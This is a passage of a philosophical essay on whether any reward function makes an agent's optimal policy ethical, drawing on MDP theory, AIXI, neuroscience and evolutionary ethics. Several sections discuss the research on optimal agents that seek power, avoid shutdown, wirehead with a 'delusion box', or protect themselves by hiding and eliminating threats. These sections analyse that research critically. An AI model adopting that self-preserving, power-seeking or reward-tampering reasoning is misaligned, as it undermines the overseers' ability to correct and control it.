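Eve's predicament cannot arise in a finite, discounted MDP, but the optimal policy still depends on the agent. The two orchard owners differed only in patience, yet their optimal policies were opposite. Optimal policies can vary far more among agents who want different things, because every fixed rule of conduct is optimal for some agent.

### A reward for every policy

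For any rule that fixes one action for each state, some reward function makes that rule the only optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. One such function gives the agent a reward of 1 when it does what the rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that always follows the rule gets 1 at every step, so its value from every state is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. No policy can do better, because 1 is the largest reward available. A policy that departs from the rule in some state, even occasionally, does worse from that state.

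A man who gets a reward of 1 for each day he tortures somebody, and 0 for every other day, has an optimal policy. The existence theorem guarantees this, just as it does for a doctor who gets a reward of 1 for each day she treats the sick.

Neither the theorem nor Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho's definition of an ethical policy excludes rigged rewards, which this one appears to be, since one has to know the policy before writing the reward down. They could exclude the torturer by arguing that some other reward has a special status, but that would be an argument in ethics. The construction also weakens their model as a description of people. If every fixed pattern of behaviour maximises some reward, then the claim that people maximise a reward rules out no such pattern until somebody specifies the reward independently.

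The construction needs rewards that depend on actions, because some behaviour is never uniquely optimal when rewards depend only on states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that alternates forever between two states when it could stay in either. If one state has a higher reward, staying there is better, and if the rewards are equal, alternating only ties with staying. This limit is easy to avoid by having each state also record the previous state and the action taken there, so that a reward for states can depend on actions too.

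The instruction "follow the optimal policy for your own reward" suits every agent, but it leads agents with different rewards to behave differently. A doctor rewarded by healing would heal, while a torturer rewarded by torture would torture. These differences in reward are the main obstacle to a common policy. Differences in circumstances are less of a problem. If the state records whether a person is rich or poor, a single policy can require the rich to give and the poor to accept help.

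### Different values, same conduct

Agents with different rewards can also share an optimal policy. Engineers found a systematic way to produce such cases while working out how to give learning agents hints, such as a small bonus for moving towards the exit of a maze. A badly chosen bonus changes which policy is optimal, so the agent may keep collecting bonuses and never leave the maze. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified bonuses that never change which policy is optimal.

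Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state and call it the state's potential. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to its reward. Over a whole lifetime the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state the agent enters is added at one step and subtracted at the next, with the same discount, so all the potentials cancel except the starting state's. This changes every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

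Suppose the patient shopkeeper has a neighbour in the same trade, with the same customers and the same discount factor of 0.9. The neighbour's reward includes a potential of 10 for being trusted and 0 for being shunned. On an average day the two get these rewards:

| Action | Shopkeeper | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Honest weight while trusted | 3 | 2 |
| Short weight while trusted | 5 | −0.5 |
| Honest weight while shunned | 1 | 2.8 |
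| Short weight while shunned | 2 | 2 |

The shopkeeper gives up some immediate gain each day by giving honest weight, but for the neighbour honesty is better even on the day itself, because losing people's trust hurts her at once and regaining it delights her. The shopkeeper is better off trusted than shunned. The neighbour is better off shunned, with an optimal value of 22.9 compared with 20 when trusted, because she has the pleasure of regaining trust ahead of her. Both still always give honest weight, and they would share an optimal policy however customers behaved, because the cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

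Ng and his coauthors also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the rewards can make the original optimal policy suboptimal, except for additions of this form and multiplication by a positive number.

Within one particular MDP, many more rewards share an optimal policy. Constant honesty would remain optimal whether cheating a trusting customer earned the shopkeeper 6 instead of 5 or disgusted her so much that it counted as −1,000. These two versions of her would behave differently only if customers stopped noticing short weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. It also discusses earlier work in which researchers could narrow down the rewards of people or agents further by observing them in several tasks instead of one.

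Even if every trading society in history required honest weights, this would be poor evidence that they shared the same values. They might all have adopted the rule only because customers everywhere notice when they get too little flour.

### What most rewards favour

Optimal policies for different rewards might still have something in common. Turner and colleagues asked whether highly capable artificial agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, as several AI researchers had informally worried. They took an MDP without its reward function and examined which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions it could be given.

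Suppose a traveller comes to a fork and has to settle somewhere for good. The left road ends at a village. The right road leads to a junction, from which she can go on to either of two towns. She cares about her average reward in the long run, so the journey doesn't matter. If the village and the two towns are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her in some order, there are six possible orders. The village is best in two of them and a town is best in four, so the right road is optimal in twice as many orders as the left.

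Larger models have the same symmetry. If a reward function makes the village best, swapping the village's reward with the northern town's makes the right road optimal. Each function that makes the village best is paired with a different function in this way, so the left road cannot be optimal for more functions than the right. The functions that make the southern town best are not among these pairs, so the right road is optimal for a majority.

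Turner and colleagues also define "most" this way. They take a reward function, consider every way of redistributing its values among the states, and count how many of these permutations favour each action. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second. For an agent that maximises average reward, the comparison depends on where each action lets it end up. The condition is stricter for a discounting agent, since the larger region must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one that matches it at every step.

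They define the power of a state as the optimal value an agent could expect from there onward if somebody picked its reward function at random:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the village has a power of ½ and the junction has a power of ⅔, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

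An agent that dies enters a state it can never leave, so it has only one possible future, while staying alive usually leaves many open. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a living player can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. For an agent that maximises average reward over time, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

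Turner and colleagues' proofs cover only optimal agents that see their whole environment. They also describe one environment in which gaining power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because they measure power as an average over reward functions, and a few with a great deal to gain can raise it. They only "conjecture" that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

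*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result beyond optimal policies to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The traveller's case shows that the tendency has little to do with choosing well. If she settled in the place she valued least, she would still take the right-hand road in four of the six orders.

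### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) changes an example from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down for good. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there over entering either room.

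Thorstad thinks this leaves the argument with two unattractive options. If most agents really would choose Dreamland, anyone worried about them could offer them one. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, the argument relies on what the agent values, and counting permutations was meant to avoid needing that information.

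The fork has the same problem. Suppose the village has four houses and the traveller can settle in any of them. If each house counts as a place, there are four places on the left and two on the right, so the left road is now optimal in two thirds of the orders. Only the description of the village has changed. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive a universal recommendation from the theorem, because which road is optimal in most orders depends on which differences between states are worth recording, and that depends partly on what matters to the agent.

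Thorstad also objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

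The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, agrees that agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people may close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In a passage that Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow also complains that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then it is uninteresting that power is useful.

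Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He drops the assumption of discounted rewards and considers an agent that maximises the expected utility of final outcomes. We know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. In his simplest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the other offers, and some more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because extra lotteries never lower the best expected utility and for some goals they raise it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Survival counts as the more powerful position if we assume that a living agent could always, by doing nothing, get whatever would have followed its death.

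Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of positions by power can guarantee that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

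| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The more useful position depends on what the agent wants, so "seek power" doesn't always single out an action. Tarsney thinks the tendency is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about nearly any outcome would be useful to almost any agent. The tendency is much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may require giving up a quiet private life.

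### Could shared means be moral principles?

Requirements to survive, gather information and keep options open would be hypothetical, even though they serve so many goals that one might propose them as the common core of an objective ethics. They would apply to unusually many agents, but only because of what those agents want. A traveller who wants only to live in the village has no reason to take the right-hand road, even if most other goals favour it, whereas a categorical requirement to take it would bind her whatever she wanted.

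These means also differ from morality in content, because morality often requires refusing a useful means. A torturer needs to stay alive and out of prison as much as a doctor does. Making a promise means giving up an option, so somebody who always kept her options open would break any promise she came to regret. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

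Cooperative rules are better candidates. If one monastery copies manuscripts and another brews beer, each would probably forbid its monks to steal from one another, because theft would disrupt the work. That rule is recognisably moral, and the monasteries arrive at it despite having different goals. But they adopt it to protect their output, which gives them no reason to object to robbing an outsider who can't retaliate.

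Constitutivist philosophers look for norms that apply to every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. The power theorems don't provide such norms, because they concern which actions suit most goals, and the answer depends on how the goals are counted.

### A policy for every possible world

We can also ask for a policy that does well in all environments, instead of varying the rewards in one. The best-known candidate is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it for an agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in.

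At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. It takes into account every computable environment, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives each one a weight. In the standard version the weight is 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward across all these environments. In other words, it maximises

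$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here ν ranges over the environments, *w* is the weight of each environment, and *V* is the value of policy π in that environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this sum as a measure of intelligence. By that measure, AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.

The weights depend on program lengths, and a program's length depends on the language. Fixing the language formally means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts, the choice hardly matters, because it changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that there is no such limit on the effect of the choice for an agent that acts.

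Their proof starts from any computable policy, such as always sitting still. They construct an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent sits still, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it moves, a punishment they call hell. Then they choose a reference machine whose weights favour this environment over AIXI's ordinary expectations by a ratio of 1 to ε, for a small ε. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior.

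While the agent sits still, the hellish environment and the ordinary expectations predict exactly the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If ε is 0.01 and the best possible life is worth 1, moving is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore sits still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it can't discover that there is no hell without moving.

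One can therefore bring any computable policy as close as one likes to the maximum score by choosing the reference machine, and an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the dogmatic machine can't simply be dismissed as unnatural. With ε at 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. Requiring short translations to and from some approved machine wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to choose that machine.

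Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that avoids weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter states that AIXI is Pareto optimal and calls this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

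Suppose a rival does better than some policy π in one environment. The two must then choose differently at some point. Another computable environment leads up to the same point, then gives 1 forever to an agent that does what π does and 0 forever to an agent that does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it isn't better overall. The same kind of rigged reward made the torturer's policy optimal, except that here the environment supplies it. The same argument shows that his policy is Pareto optimal too.

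Leike and Hutter find one standard that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet. It requires a policy's value to approach the optimum, on average over time, in every computable environment. Meeting it requires so much exploration that the agent must try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the standard without living well, by falling into an inescapable trap where rewards are very low but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

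Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho could reply that people need a policy only for the world they live in, so there is no need to consider every computable world. That is reasonable, but people don't start out knowing which world they live in, and the dogmatic prior shows how a way of life can prevent its followers from finding out. For example, someone who never breaks a taboo gets no direct evidence of what would happen if she did.

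### Would intelligent agents agree on what to want?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. For example, a brilliant agent could spend its existence computing digits of π without concluding that this was pointless. If the thesis is right, sufficiently intelligent agents would not necessarily come to want the same things, so one policy might not suit them all. The review relates the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce one by itself.

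The reward of 1 for obeying a rule gives some support to the thesis, because an agent with that reward and unlimited ability to plan would follow the rule, however odd it was. But this assumes that the agent keeps caring about the reward however much it comes to understand, which critics dispute. Some philosophers think that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, an agent that understood ethics could not be wholly indifferent to it.

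Others think some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. An MDP whose states record the day of the week can represent this man, and he has an optimal policy. If he is irrational, we can't show it with the theory of optimal policies, which gives us a way to judge policies by rewards but no way to judge the rewards. The theory therefore can't settle the dispute between Bostrom and these critics.

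*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes cases in which an intelligent agent has reason to change its own goal, though it doesn't claim that any goal is irrational. Because these cases depend on the agent's environment, the paper presents them as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis but not to a weak one. An agent that changes its goal because of its surroundings needn't change it for a morally better one.

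Thorstad's objection is about likelihood. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad takes such answers as a sign that capable systems need not have a crude understanding of morality. But a single answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, and the orthogonality thesis allows for an agent that can explain moral reasons without caring about them.

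A moral realist can accept the thesis. Tarsney states it as the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, and his examples of such goals include "the objective moral good". There could be moral facts that some very intelligent agents ignore, just as some well-informed smokers ignore facts about health.

Even if an intelligent mind can have any goal, agreement could still be common. According to the convergent morality thesis, a substantial share of possible minds, including human ones, would end up with roughly the same values if they reflected on them thoroughly. Its defenders point out that people often change their moral views for reasons their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and that many of us trust the moral judgment of those who have thought longer and harder than we have. This would be surprising if values were as arbitrary as a favourite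 colour. Defenders add that evolution has repeatedly produced similar solutions to similar problems. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and squid, and social life may likewise push very different creatures towards similar values.

The evidence comes almost entirely from humans, who share an ancestry and have influenced one another for millennia. Conformity could explain much of their agreement. Even among people, it is unclear whether reflection would keep bringing values together or eventually expose differences that no argument could remove. The case is reasonably good for creatures much like us but speculative for minds with a different origin.

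Moral realism doesn't imply that all minds would converge on one policy, since some might never find the moral facts or care about them. Convergence wouldn't prove realism either, because minds might agree after facing similar pressures or striking a bargain. Suppose a monastery that brews beer wants a field for barley, and a monastery that copies books wants it for sheep, whose skins make parchment. They might agree to divide the field and both keep to the boundary for centuries. An observer would see two monasteries following the same policy, but the brewers would still want the whole field for barley.

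## Which reward would make the optimal policy a moral one?

Agreement between the two monasteries wouldn't show which reward, if either, is the moral one, so the candidates need a direct test. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho mention dopamine, the individual's well-being, survival, the happiness of all humanity, and a hierarchy running from the individual to the species. One way to test a reward is to ask how an agent would behave if it maximised only that reward. This test relies on people's moral judgments, which may not be reliable.

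### Dopamine and pleasure

Many dopamine neurons respond to surprises more than to rewards as such. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe a landmark study of macaques by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue predicting one appeared. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward made no difference to them. This pattern closely matches the reward prediction error in temporal difference learning, an algorithm that revises its estimate of a state's value after every step:

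$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *V* is its current estimate of each state's value. If the patient shopkeeper knows that being trusted is worth 30 to her, a day of honest trade gives an error of 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. Her dopamine neurons would not respond to the day's earnings, however good her life was.

As long as her estimates stay fixed, maximising prediction errors would lead her to the same policy as maximising earnings. The formula adds a potential, *V*, to the reward, and Ng and his coauthors proved that such additions never change which policy is optimal. On this reading, we can't learn from dopamine which reward she should have, because it depends on a reward she already has. If her estimates can change, the potentials no longer cancel. A shopkeeper who could make herself forget every night that customers trust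 her would have a pleasant surprise every morning, so forgetting could be a better policy than running the shop well.

The account also has exceptions. Dudhabhate and Costa report that some dopamine neurons show no such pattern, and that dopamine release in one brain region rises as animals approach a reward they fully expect. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) find in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that some predictions of temporal difference learning conflict with experiments.

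The difference between a reward and a signal about reward matters in addiction. Learning normally stops once estimates of reward are accurate, because the prediction error is then zero. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes a model by Redish in which a drug raises dopamine directly, so the error stays positive however often somebody takes the drug, and its estimated value keeps rising. According to *Disordered gambling*, recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine support the model, but the human evidence is more mixed.

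The addict in Redish's model overestimates the drug's value if dopamine only signals reward, but he may be valuing it correctly if dopamine *is* the reward. In that case, if he had a secure supply and no great risk of an early death, taking the drug could be his optimal policy, and therefore ethical by the Madrid paper's definition.

Dopamine is a poor measure of pleasure too. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that it drives wanting, not liking, and that drugs can make some people want them more without liking them more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that blocking dopamine receptors reduced how much food or drug people wanted but not how pleasant they rated it. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes experiments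 in which addicts responded strongly to drug-related choices while saying the drug was worth relatively little to them.

Pleasure itself is a more serious candidate. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brains. If pleasure is the only reward and the machine supplies more of it than ordinary life, the optimal policy is to plug in permanently. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of doing so.

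Refusing to plug in may partly reflect a preference for whatever life one already has. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, many chose to stay. *The Addict in Us all* offers a different reason to doubt that people want only pleasure. It argues that enjoying a food typically makes us want the food itself, and that this desire then motivates us regardless of how much pleasure we expect. A hedonist could reply that people want the wrong things, but cases where other people depend on the person in the machine are harder to answer. A father who plugs in and enjoys the experience of feeding his daughter, while she goes hungry outside, gets as much pleasure as if he had fed her.

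Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine a similar choice for an artificial agent modelled on AIXI. The agent can program a "delusion box" that sits between the world and its sensors and alters what it observes, including its reward. They argue that a reward-maximising agent would set the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 forever.

Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box gives an expected reward of at least *P*. Leaving it alone gives at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because even a world without a box can't pay more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

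$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from ordinary life will choose the box if it is more than 2/3 sure of it. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The required probability rises with the reward the agent expects from ordinary life, but an agent certain of the box would choose it over any life that gives less than the maximum reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. *AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates the same conclusion with an agent on a grid with one tile where it can set its own reward signal to about 10¹⁶, and describes doing so as almost by definition the most rational choice for a reward maximiser.

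*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over what it observes. The father's reward would then depend on whether his daughter has actually eaten, and the tank would no longer appeal to him. This seems the right kind of repair, but it needs an accurate model and somebody to specify which facts about the world matter. We would include whether the daughter has eaten only because we already think it matters.

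### Survival

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose program the world can damage. The box gives this agent the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it has only itself left to protect. Under some simplifying conditions, its optimal behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

A person who cared only about her own survival would never take any risk to pull a stranger from a river, and she would take the last place in a lifeboat from a child. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for an agent to reach safety. A survival reward gives the agent no reason to negotiate with someone it could kill just as safely.

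Survival and reproduction can conflict, though Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho treat them together as the ultimate goals of living things. Natural selection favours reproductive success, which can explain why parents risk their lives for their children. But reproduction is an even worse moral standard than survival. In some circumstances male lions kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the mothers are soon ready to mate with them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this example to argue that we would have had very different values if we had evolved more like lions. If a man's reward were the number of copies of his genes, killing his stepchildren could be optimal wherever he could escape punishment.

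The Madrid paper's preferred reward is the survival of humanity, which avoids these examples by including everybody. But suppose a government could raise humanity's chance of surviving the century from 0.9000 to 0.9001 by imprisoning for life a million innocent people whose expertise might one day help somebody start a catastrophic epidemic. If the reward is 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, imprisonment is optimal. It would still be optimal if it raised the chance by only one in a billion, or required a hundred million prisoners, because the reward includes nothing to weigh against the gain.

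A defender could reply that a one in ten thousand chance of saving eight billion people saves 800,000 lives on average, before counting later generations. Some people would accept the imprisonment for that reason. But that argument relies on the value of people's lives, and the million prisoners' lives have value too. Under the survival reward itself, a world of ten thousand people in bunkers is as good as a world of eight billion flourishing people, provided humanity is equally likely to last in both.

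It also gives little guidance about ordinary conduct. Whether the shopkeeper cheats customers probably makes no difference to humanity's survival. If it makes none, cheating and honesty are both optimal, so both count as ethical. If it makes a tiny difference, nobody knows whether cheating raises or lowers the chance of survival.

### Did evolution track moral truth?

A defender of survival could reply that our horror at the lion or the prison is a product of evolution and proves nothing. Street's dilemma develops this worry, though she aims it at moral realism. She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced human values, including the beliefs that survival is worth promoting, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to moral truths that don't depend on what we think.

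If natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, then forming moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might land there, but only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection can't correct our course, because it always tests some value judgments against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

If there is a relation, the realist's natural explanation is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks a simpler explanation is better. Someone who feels that she ought to return a favour gets the benefits of cooperation, much as someone who pulls her hand from a hot surface avoids a burn. To explain why such feelings spread, a biologist needs to know what behaviour they produced, but not whether they were true. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing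 Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail, so this part of the dilemma is still disputed.

If the right policy is the one that best serves survival, it is easy to explain why our moral judgments would track it. But selection acted mostly on whether our ancestors left descendants, so the explanation works best when the reward is the survival of genes, and that reward can favour killing stepchildren. Our ancestors had little opportunity to evolve a sense of what would keep the whole species alive. The claim that survival is what matters is also a value judgment, and a judgment in favour of one's own survival is the first on Street's list of those that selection would encourage. Anyone who distrusts our horror at the prison because it evolved should distrust this judgment for the same reason.

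In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue for a more plausible version of the tracking account, in which some moral truths are facts about cooperation. On their view, a moral maxim is true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms, meaning a set that would help a group produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough for cooperation to last. Such facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a village can be wrong about whether its rules for sharing water will keep the peace.

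People also benefit from getting these facts right, because others choose partners who seem trustworthy, and often the most reliable way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that people can find better norms by noticing how their actions make others feel, by watching how neighbours with different norms fare, and by belonging to a group that outlasts its rivals because its norms work. They argue that people accepted the maxim against cruelty because it was true, and that it helped to end public executions. They conjecture that people would have judged cruelty differently if cooperation had depended on wide support for cruel punishment.

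Sterelny and Fraser claim only partial success for morality. They compare it with ancient astronomy, which helped people navigate and keep time despite its myths. People also use moral beliefs to show which group they belong to and to coordinate with their neighbours. A man who talks to women where custom forbids it may suffer for it, even though the custom prevents useful cooperation. These uses help explain why moral beliefs vary so much and contain so many errors.

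On Sterelny and Fraser's account, no single set of norms is optimal. The best sets depend on a group's size, diversity and way of life, and good norms give people decent results across many situations without maximising anything in each. Sterelny and Fraser therefore defend objective moral facts without claiming that one policy is optimal for everyone. This makes their position more cautious than the Madrid paper's and easier to defend.

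*Morality and evolution 2* largely accepts Sterelny and Fraser's account of these facts but objects that it isn't the kind of realism moral realists have traditionally defended. Facts about cooperation concern means to an end, while people treat "murder is wrong" as a rule to follow for its own sake. Sterelny and Fraser accept that morality began as a form of prudence, but they think evolution has made our commitment to morality genuine, so that it motivates us even when it doesn't benefit us. They also allow that an optimal package might include taking pleasure in the pain of people who deserve to suffer.

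For cooperation to last, the norms must give *almost* everyone a reason to continue. So a group could mistreat a few people who have nothing to trade and no power to resist, and lose very little cooperation. This is surely wrong, and it must be wrong because of what happens to those people.

### Everyone's welfare

A reward that includes everyone's welfare would count the prisoners and the powerless. The best-known argument for such a reward is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which the Madrid paper doesn't mention. It concerns a planner who chooses on behalf of a fixed group of people, often without knowing how things will turn out. The theorem makes three assumptions:

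1. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The planner does the same with a utility function of her own.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n + c$$

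By the third assumption, the planner's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two outcomes. Each person's utility for the coin toss is the average of her utilities for the two outcomes, and the planner's utility is likewise the average of hers. Averaging two lists of individual utilities therefore averages the planner's utilities too, and a biased coin gives the same result for weighted averages. A function with this property must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. If the planner must also favour any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, her choices can be represented with positive weights.

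This result is impressive because none of the assumptions involves adding people's welfare together. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of them. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second. Suppose two equally sick patients need the only dose of a medicine. If their welfare counts equally, giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have the same expected sum. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but a planner who maximises the sum has no reason to prefer it.

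The theorem also does not determine the weights. Suppose a village can afford either to drain Ann's field or to repair Ben's mill. Draining the field gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, while repairing the mill gives Ann 0 and Ben 6. With equal weights, the village should drain the field. But a utility scale of this kind has no natural unit, so Ben's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were doubled. His utility for the repair would then be 12, and with equal weights the village should repair the mill. Ann's and Ben's choices, even between gambles, cannot show which scale is right.

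Setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would treat someone whose outcomes range from dull to pleasant exactly like someone whose outcomes range from agony to joy. Harsanyi thought that we can compare people's welfare by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. We do this all the time, and nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is usually worse for one person than a pinprick is for another. Such comparisons can rule out many policies, but they are much too rough to give each person's welfare the exact number that the reward function of an MDP requires.

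Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and might not measure how well off they are. If Ann is more cautious than Ben, her utilities will differ from his even if every outcome is equally good for both. The theorem would then prove that the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but not that those utilities measure welfare. The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people, so it doesn't determine how to count those who will exist only if humanity survives, although the case for preventing extinction rests mostly on them.

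### Several levels at once

The Madrid paper's hierarchy of objectives lets an agent care about itself, its group and humanity together. Suppose a fisherman can take a full catch or leave some fish for the village to breed from. The full catch scores 5 for him and 2 for the village, and the smaller catch scores 3 and 6. If his own score has weight *w* and the village's has 1 − *w*, the full catch is better when

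$$5w + 2(1-w) > 3w + 6(1-w)$$

This simplifies to *w* > 2/3. At a weight of 0.6 he should leave some fish, which scores 4.2 against 3.8 for taking everything. At 0.7 he should take everything, which scores 4.1 against 3.9. An optimal policy exists at every weight, so he can't use the existence theorem to choose one. The threshold also depends on the units. If he doubled every village score, perhaps by counting fish instead of pairs of fish, he would need a weight above 0.8 to justify taking everything.

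Biologists might be able to measure how strongly selection has acted on individuals and on groups. These measurements could explain why the fisherman cares about the village as much as he does, but they wouldn't show whether he cares enough. Being descended from a long line of successful raiders doesn't reduce what a man owes his neighbours.

Adding the scores also excludes some reasonable compromises. Suppose a third catch would score 3.9 for the fisherman and 3.9 for the village. It is the most equal of the three, and neither of the others scores higher for both. But no weighting gives it the highest total, because one of the others always totals at least 4.

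### When the agent is unsure which reward is right

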